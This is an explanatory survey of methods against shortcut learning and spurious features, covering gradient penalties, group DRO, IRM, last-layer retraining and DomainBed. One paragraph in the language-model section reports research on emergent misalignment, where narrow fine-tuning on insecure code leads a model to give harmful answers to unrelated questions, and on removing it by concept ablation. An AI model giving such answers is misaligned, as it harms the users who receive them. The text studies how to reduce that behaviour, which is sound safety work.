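Even when the condition holds, the split compares a fixed predictor with its own average. A penalty changes the whole course of training, so it can also increase the first term. The older penalty may have done this on ISIC.

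A real feature is often partly valid and partly spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* gives an example from optimisation, where a model uses 59 numerical summaries of a mathematical function to predict how often one search algorithm will beat another on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly without changing their order doesn't affect which algorithm wins, but it changes 23 of the summaries.

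Performance was measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A model with all 59 summaries scored 0.85 on the original functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model with only the 36 unaffected summaries scored 0.45 on both. A model with all the summaries calculated from the ranks of the values scored 0.66 on both. Deleting the 23 summaries therefore removed useful information along with the shortcut, and using ranks kept some of that information. But using ranks still lowered the score on the original functions by 0.19, which is a real loss for anyone who never works with stretched ones.

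A medical feature such as age could be partly valid in the same way, and removing it might affect some groups of patients more than others.

### Removing a concept from a language model

Masks are harder to draw for text, but a developer can still list words that the model should ignore. Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test set, they inserted one of the two words at random. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and penalised its sensitivity to the numerical representations of words they had listed as spurious. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 50% average accuracy, no better than guessing. Applying the penalty at the training points raised this to 71%, and the adversarial version of the penalty raised it to 87%.

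Many unwanted features of text are not particular words. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues work on the model's internal activations instead, the lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. They first use interpretability tools to find directions in these activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. If $v$ is such a direction, scaled to length one, they replace each activation $a$ during fine-tuning with

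$$a-(a\cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss stays the same, but fine-tuning can't reduce it by using that direction at the places where the researchers remove it.

One of the three tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the chosen directions made these answers about ten times less common, without lowering performance on the fine-tuning task. The training data was unchanged and contained no examples of the unrelated questions.

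This result is encouraging because the harmful answers appeared outside the training task, and higher accuracy on that task would not have prevented them. The method still depends on finding the right directions. Someone has to interpret each one, and a model might represent the same concept partly along a direction that nobody removed.

### Finding the feature to name

Someone has to suspect a feature before any of these methods can suppress it. G-AUDIT, a tool that Drenkow and colleagues described in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, helps find such features in a dataset before anyone trains the final model. For each attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the hospital, it estimates utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores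 high on both, as the hospital would in the data of Zech and colleagues, could easily become a shortcut.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to skin-lesion images, health records and intensive-care data. Its results are hypotheses, since a legitimate sign of disease can also be useful and detectable. It also can't flag an attribute that nobody recorded.

Other tools look for traces of an attribute inside a trained model. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines many detectors because individual detectors are unreliable. In a test on artificial data with no shortcut, three of its twelve methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven to agree eliminated them. However, the same rule would miss weak shortcuts, since only five methods detected the weakest one tested.

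Ross and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require naming a feature in advance. They trained a network, masked the parts of each input to which it was most sensitive, trained another, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy of a network trained on normal digits. But some later networks relied on the grey squares again, so an expert still has to examine the networks and choose among them.

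### When one shortcut replaces another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to measure how far a model turns to another shortcut when it loses one. Each picture shows a car, and the task is to classify it as a city car, such as a hatchback, or a country car, such as a truck. The background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training pictures.

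They tested methods that use group labels instead of masks. One discards pictures until the labelled groups are equal in size. The table shows its accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training data, and how many points that accuracy fell when the background, the object or both didn't match the car.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy, usual mix | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
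|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object only | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Suppressing the background more than tripled the loss from a mismatched object, and suppressing the object nearly quadrupled the loss from a mismatched background. Using both labels largely solved the problem, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%, probably because this left few training pictures, since only 0.25% had both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

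Using only background labels still reduced the loss when both cues were wrong, from 69 points to 36, so a developer concerned mainly about that case would be better off than with ordinary training.

The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. To test whether networks rely on it, they made ImageNet-W by adding a watermark to every validation picture. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often classified other objects as cartons.

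They then retrained only the last layer of such a network on pictures with altered textures. The network handled misleading textures slightly better, but adding the watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. Retraining on watermarked pictures cut the overall drop in accuracy caused by the watermark from 25.4 points to 5.8, while the drop caused by misleading backgrounds barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3. Reducing reliance on one shortcut clearly increased reliance on another in UrbanCars, where the researchers planted both, but had little such effect in this experiment.

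Li and colleagues did not test gradient penalties. Ghitu and colleagues accept that their own method has the same weakness if the masks cover only some of the shortcuts.

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy that trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and another classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, its accuracy was 96.7% on the usual mix and fell by only 5.9 points when both cues were wrong. It doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but the developer has to list the kinds of shortcut in advance and be able to alter each one.

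## Requiring good performance in every group or environment

Masks and gradient penalties require someone to specify which part of the input a model should ignore. Other objectives instead require someone to divide the training examples into groups or environments, and they reward a model for doing well in all of them. They rely on the fact that a spurious link usually holds in most of the data but weakens or reverses in some part of it.

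### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, now a standard test for such objectives. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of a forest, a lake or the sea. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds of each type appear on the matching background.

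| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that reads only the background is right about 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95%, but wrong about every picture in the two small groups. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four sizes but list them against the wrong groups.)

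In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear on each background, so there are enough mismatched pictures to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy. A model that classified birds by background alone would therefore still average 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

### Minimising the largest group loss

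Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the training data from group $g$. The trained model doesn't need to know which group a new example belongs to.

In the two-hospital example, this change reverses the ranking of the models. The table divides the patients into four groups by hospital and diagnosis. For each set of features, it gives the cross-entropy of the model with the lowest average loss.

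| Features used | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| Mark and lungs | 0.252 | 1.665 |
| Lungs | 0.500 | 0.500 |

ERM favours using both features, while group DRO favours using the lungs alone. No model that uses these two features can get its largest group loss below 0.500, because the largest loss is at least the unweighted average over the groups. The lowest possible value of that average is 0.500, since the mark would carry no information about the diagnosis if the four groups were equally common.

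The model that group DRO selects depends on how the groups are chosen. If the developer divided the patients only by hospital, the model that uses both features would have a loss of 0.252 at each hospital, and group DRO would still select a model that uses the mark. The objective doesn't refer to any feature, but someone who defines groups like those in Waterbirds already suspects that a model might rely on the background.

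Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$. At each training step, they draw an example from some group, measure its loss $\ell$, multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$ and rescale all the weights to add up to one. They then update the network as usual, but scale the update by the group's weight. Suppose four groups start at 25% each, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, and one group's loss stays at 2 while the others stay at 0.1. After ten updates for every group, the high-loss group has 69% of the weight. Once its loss falls to the level of the others, the weights stop changing. An earlier algorithm chose the worst group at every step, which could make training unstable. Adjusting the weights gradually takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

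A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. On Waterbirds this did nearly as well as group DRO, with 88.0% worst-group accuracy compared with 91.4%. But on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal weighting corrects only for size.

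### A network that fits everything

Group DRO can fail with large networks because they can fit every training example. If the loss is close to zero on every training picture, it is close to zero in every group, so the largest group loss is nearly the same for all networks that fit the data this well. A network like this can still do badly on new pictures from a small group, since it may have memorised the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land instead of learning to recognise waterbirds.

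Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO works much better when something stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly, such as much stronger weight decay or a very short training run. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on Waterbirds.

| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| To convergence, usual weight decay | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
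| Weight decay 10,000 times stronger | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO does no better than ERM without strong regularisation. That was true for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. Both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The conclusion is too strong for Waterbirds, where group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on the worst group even with the usual settings.

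Regularisation makes ERM worse on the smallest group, waterbirds on land. A network that can't fit every training example will make some errors, and this group makes up only about 1% of the average loss that ERM minimises. Group DRO gives errors on this group more weight.

Models also generalise less well on small groups. In the group DRO network with strong weight decay, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, the best value they found on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

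With the best settings, group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points. On CelebA, it lowered average accuracy by 2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 41. These are good trade-offs for anyone who cares about the small groups, but Sagawa and colleagues tuned the Waterbirds settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. They acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set.

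Training with inexact groups can still improve worst-group accuracy. One experiment on CelebA replaced the label for sex with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same weight decay.

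### One classifier for every environment

Group DRO protects a model against new mixtures of the training groups. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted models that would also work in environments unlike any in training. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Cows and grass are strongly linked in both countries, but the different percentages suggest that the link isn't a stable property of cows.

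Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. If $\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ is the classifier that uses them and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

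Checking each constraint means solving another training problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They let $\Phi$ produce the final output, multiply it by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and measure whether any environment would benefit from a different multiplier:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

They tested it on Coloured MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with two labels. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and 5 to 9 the other, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape can predict the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

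A model that uses only colour can learn to be 85% confident from the pooled data. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second. With cross-entropy, the gradient in the penalty is the model's log-odds (here 1.73) times the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The two gradients are therefore about $+0.087$ and $-0.087$, and their squares add to 0.015. A model that uses only shape and is 75% confident is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

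The colour model has a total cross-entropy of 0.845 over the two environments, lower than the shape model's 1.125. The penalty reverses this ranking only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. In practice $\lambda$ has to be higher still, because a less confident colour model can have a smaller penalty with only slightly less accurate probabilities.

| Training | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
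|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost in the test environment, even though nothing in training explicitly identified colour as the spurious feature. But removing the colour did better on both measures, so a developer who knows the spurious feature and can remove it cleanly doesn't need IRM here.

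### Where invariance fails

IRM fails on the two-hospital example. If the hospitals are the environments, each mark appears in only one of them, so a model that uses both the mark and the lungs can adjust to each hospital's rate of pneumonia and be optimal at both. This model satisfies the constraint and has the lowest loss, so IRM would select it even though it depends on the mark. Coloured MNIST avoids this problem because both colours occur in both environments. Real scans may have the problem, since Zech and colleagues found that a network could almost always identify the hospital.

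*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In the paper's model, the core features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationships between the $d_e$ environmental features and the label vary. The input is a function of all these features.

When that function is linear, the outcome depends on the number of training environments, $E$. If $E$ is greater than $d_e$, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best predictor that uses only core features. If $E$ is $d_e$ or smaller and the environments differ enough from one another, IRM selects a predictor that uses environmental features, because at least one such predictor satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best core-only predictor.

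For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. For positive examples, their means are 2 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 2 in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both environments, so it looks exactly like a core feature. In a new environment with means of $-2$ and $-1$, the sum would indicate the wrong label. A third training environment would show that the sum is unstable, unless the means there also added up to 3.

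Photographs could have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets have thousands of environments. Coloured MNIST has two environments and essentially one spurious feature, so it is an unusually favourable case.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features for inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ERM model everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall outside the region where it uses only core features. With 100 environmental features and a moderately large region, at most about four in a million do. But if a new environment is far enough away, the predictor behaves like an ERM model on nearly all of that environment's inputs. If the spurious links are also strongly reversed there, it gets almost every answer wrong.

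This proof shows that the IRM penalty can't exclude such a predictor, but not that training would find one. On Coloured MNIST, training found a much better predictor. However, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided a different coloured version of the digits into environments in two ways, and IRM did no better than ERM with either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical penalty on variants of Coloured MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

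### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and IRM both train the whole network with a new objective, on the assumption that networks trained with ERM learn the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this assumption is often false. They trained networks on Waterbirds with ERM, then tested them on the original images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, usual test | Worst group, grey background |
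|---|---|---|
| Half the backgrounds match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds could recognise birds almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. It had learned useful features for birds but gave too much weight to the background when both were present.

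Kirichenko and colleagues remedy this by training a network with ERM, keeping its features, and replacing its last layer with one fitted to a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. The new layer is a logistic regression, which takes minutes to train. The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets, including CivilComments, where the task is to detect abusive comments. The group DRO figures come from earlier work.

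| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| ERM, last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, which is also about the same drop as with group DRO. Retraining needs group labels only for the small balanced set, whereas group DRO needs them for the whole training set.

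ERM may therefore have learned the core feature even when the worst-group score is low. If it has, a developer may need only balanced data for the final step, not a new objective for the whole network. But the network still contains the brittle or spurious features, and a later classifier trained on unbalanced data could use them again.

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them features for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images that combined two pictures, including Shah and colleagues' images of digits above vehicles. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained only on vehicles. When the digit always matched, the new layer recovered the vehicle much less well, although it could still recover simpler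 pictures, such as clothes, used in place of vehicles. A network can therefore learn a feature without using it in its answers, but shortcuts that always match the label also seem to impair learning.

Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on how a network handles texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the network then followed the shape 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4%. Training a whole network on the altered pictures raised this to 81.4%. Both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

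*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state-of-the-art approach. Newer comparisons are less uniform. *SAGE* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.9% for last-layer retraining, 89.9% for group DRO and 73.2% for ERM. Its worst-group figures for last-layer retraining are identical to those from 2022, including the margins of error, so they were probably copied rather than measured independently.

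The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than last-layer retraining did. The study suggests this is because group DRO can change every layer. Most of the training sets had only 800 examples, and with so little data, ERM may not learn the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it, though the study doesn't establish this. Group DRO took longer and lowered the network's confidence, and sometimes its accuracy, on the majority groups.

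### Training without group labels

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network with ERM, finds the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. This assumes the first network's errors come mainly from the groups where the spurious link fails. If many of the misclassified examples are instead mislabelled or difficult, the second round of training will give extra weight to the wrong examples.

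Most of these methods also use group labels for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares, including those that train without group labels, use worst-group accuracy to select the final model. JTT, for example, reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when its developers tuned it with group labels. Without any group labels, it scored 40.6% in *SAGE*'s comparison, below the 44.6% for ERM.

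Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose MARLA, which changes only a small part of the last layer. They train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data. On the other 20%, they calculate the probability $p$ that the network gives each example's correct label, and weight the example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$. With $\gamma=4$, an example where $p$ is 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one where it is 0.9.

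They then find the few directions in which the network's features vary most among these weighted examples. If $e(x)$ is the list of features for an input and the columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ directions, the corrected output is

$$f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}e(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the original output and the small matrix $A$ is the only thing they train. The correction can't use any other direction, which limits how much it can overfit. When they let it change the whole last layer instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% for the restricted version.

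The next table gives worst-group accuracy in their tests without group labels. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, and GRACE is a register of patients with acute heart disease.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Last layer retrained | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | not reported |
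| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 94.2% |

MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets tested. On GRACE, where ERM already did well in every group, JTT lowered worst-group accuracy by 26 points, so trying to help unknown groups can do considerable harm. On CheXpert, MARLA improved worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%.

These results come from the method's own developers, and Waterbirds is an easier test than the phrase "without group labels" suggests. The developers chose the settings by accuracy on the worst class in the validation set. The standard validation set has balanced backgrounds, so a rule that used only the background would score just 50% on each class and be easy to spot. The same rule would score 95% on each class if the validation set resembled the training data. The gain on CelebA is better evidence because nobody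 balanced that validation set by sex.

Developers often know only some of the relevant groups. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the population contains at least one group whose omission from group DRO either leaves ERM as one of the best solutions or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group. The proof doesn't establish how often such harm occurs. In their CheXpert experiment, race was the only known attribute, but the test also divided patients by sex. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 69.6%, while IRM reached 71.4% and MARLA 73.4%. All three lowered average accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The results for group DRO and IRM varied by more than 7 points between runs, so the ranking of the three is uncertain.

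MARLA depends on the first network giving low probabilities to the correct labels in the groups that need help. Mislabelled examples get low probabilities too, and a network can make confident errors of a kind that doesn't appear in the held-out data. MARLA changes only the last layer, so like every such method, it can't add a core feature that the network never learned.

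## The case that accuracy is enough

Adversarial training, gradient penalties and group objectives all need extra information from a developer, such as a list of allowed changes, a mask or group labels. Defenders of ERM would put that effort into more varied data and a larger model instead. They argue that whatever makes a model more accurate on familiar data also makes it more accurate on shifted data, so robustness doesn't need a separate objective. Two large experiments support this argument.

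### An equal contest

Domain generalisation is the study of models that are trained on several environments and then tested on a new one. By 2020 the field had dozens of methods, but their inventors had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed to compare them on equal terms. The comparison covered ERM and eight alternatives, including group DRO and IRM, on seven image datasets. One of these, PACS, shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a network can be trained on three styles and tested on the fourth.

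"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error on the training data, with eight other training methods. The study hid each environment in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method, and repeated the whole process three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. With settings chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden environments, while the other methods' averages ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

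Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM networks also beat the best published results they knew of, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each picture). They accept that the older methods might have improved with the same changes, but in their own comparison every method had them, and none beat ERM's average by more than a percentage point.

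The winning recipe combined the plain objective with data augmentation, though. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained on recoloured pictures learns to rely less on colour, but someone still has to judge that colour doesn't matter.

Some later methods do better than ERM, but the size of the gain is hard to establish because it depends on which ERM result is used for comparison. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method. The best method is 3.5 points above ERM in the same table, but only 1.6 points above the ERM score from DomainBed six years earlier.

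### Choosing settings without data from the target

Each of these methods has settings to choose, such as the strength $\lambda$ of the IRM penalty. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to these choices, as with the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, because the held-out data come from the training environments. Using it to choose the settings can cancel the effect of a new objective.

In Coloured MNIST, for example, a network that uses only colour is 85% accurate on held-out data from the two training environments, and one that uses only shape is 75% accurate. If a search over $\lambda$ produces both, the developer will keep the colour network, which is only 10% accurate in the test environment.

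Leaving out one training environment at a time doesn't help here. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so a network that learns colour from one and is tested on the other again averages 85%. Only data from the test environment would show that the shape network is better.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings. Their Coloured MNIST figures are averages over tests that each held out a different environment, so they aren't directly comparable with the result of the single test that Arjovsky and colleagues ran.

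| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM, all datasets | Other eight methods | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, training environments | 67.0% | 65.5–67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.1–64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 68.2–69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When networks were selected using data from the hidden environment, IRM beat ERM by nearly 12 points on Coloured MNIST. The IRM penalty did produce better networks there, but nobody could have picked them out without that data. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM, even when networks were selected the same way.

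Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the last row a fair benchmark, because it uses the test environment. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, and that any such rule assumes something untestable about how the new environment relates to the old ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained weights may also leak information about the test environment.

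DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that a developer with no data from the target has little reason to expect any of these eight methods to beat well-tuned ERM. This is a narrower claim than that special objectives are unnecessary.

### Accuracy on the line

The other experiment tested whether a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks. They scored each model on two test sets, one from the same distribution as the training data and one from a shifted distribution, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

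The points usually fell close to a straight line (an $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect fit).

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
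| Camera-trap photographs, no pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which that share of a bell curve lies below. This stretches the range near 100%. Suppose a shift lowers every model by half a unit on this scale. A model that is 90% accurate on familiar data then falls to about 78%, and one that is 99% accurate falls to about 97%. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate after the shift, and they lose fewer percentage points.

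On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or share of the training data (from 1% to 80%) moved it along the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy. If that pattern held everywhere, a developer who wanted a robust model could simply pursue in-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether raising familiar accuracy is the only or best way to raise shifted accuracy. They also report exceptions, such as Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong augmentation only reduced it. Choosing the model that was most accurate at the familiar hospitals would therefore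 have done almost nothing to ensure accuracy at the new one, and a wrong choice matters more in tumour detection than in most tasks.

### When better models do worse

In some settings, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are less accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces one such case to wrong labels in the training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. A model can use these features to memorise the wrong labels, and this may do no harm until the data shift.

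As a rough illustration, suppose a classifier sums one core feature, which contributes 1 towards the right answer, and 100 independent nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1. If the nuisance features each have a standard deviation of 0.1 in familiar data, their weighted total is typically about 0.1, and the classifier is almost never wrong. If a shift raises their standard deviation to 2, the total is typically about 2, and the classifier is wrong about 31% of the time. A classifier with no weight on the nuisance features would be unaffected. When the models that memorise most are also slightly more accurate on familiar data, choosing by accuracy means picking the worse model for shifted data. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on shifted data under conditions of this kind, and note that shortcuts can have the same effect by crowding out core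 features.

The failures that biologists report are often larger, but they bear less directly on the argument. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, cites a 2020 paper about a network trained on more than three million camera-trap pictures from 18 American projects. The network was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but its accuracy fell as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

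That drop is a strong reason to doubt that three million varied pictures are enough, but it is the worst of several results. A steep drop is also compatible with a straight line, since every model might lose accuracy while the ranking stays the same. And it doesn't show that another objective would have done better. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray give another example that is more relevant to the ranking. In work on the postures of birds in flocks, the models with the best standard scores didn't give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand. They call most current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses, but a handful of examples can't establish that.

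### Tests that leave the shortcut intact

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) accept the straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy but dispute what it means. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that a test can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if the shift makes that feature harmful, and they show that the line disappears when it does. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show the line, so they consider those datasets unfit for measuring robustness to spurious features.

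In the two-hospital example, the mark rule was 90% accurate and the lung rule 80%. Suppose another hospital prints the same two marks, but they match the diagnosis for only 85% of its patients. The mark rule is still more accurate, and a researcher who tested both rules there would conclude that familiar accuracy is a good guide. If the match falls to 70%, the ranking reverses. For that to happen, the link between mark and disease has to become weaker than the evidence from the lungs, though it doesn't have to flip. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, states a similar condition.

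DomainBed mostly fails this test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observe that, outside Coloured MNIST, moving to a new environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to the labels. *Spawrious* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that the later satellite images in the table above are a new challenge but don't reverse the links found in training. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that shifted test sets for question answering also differ widely in how well they reveal a model's known shortcuts.

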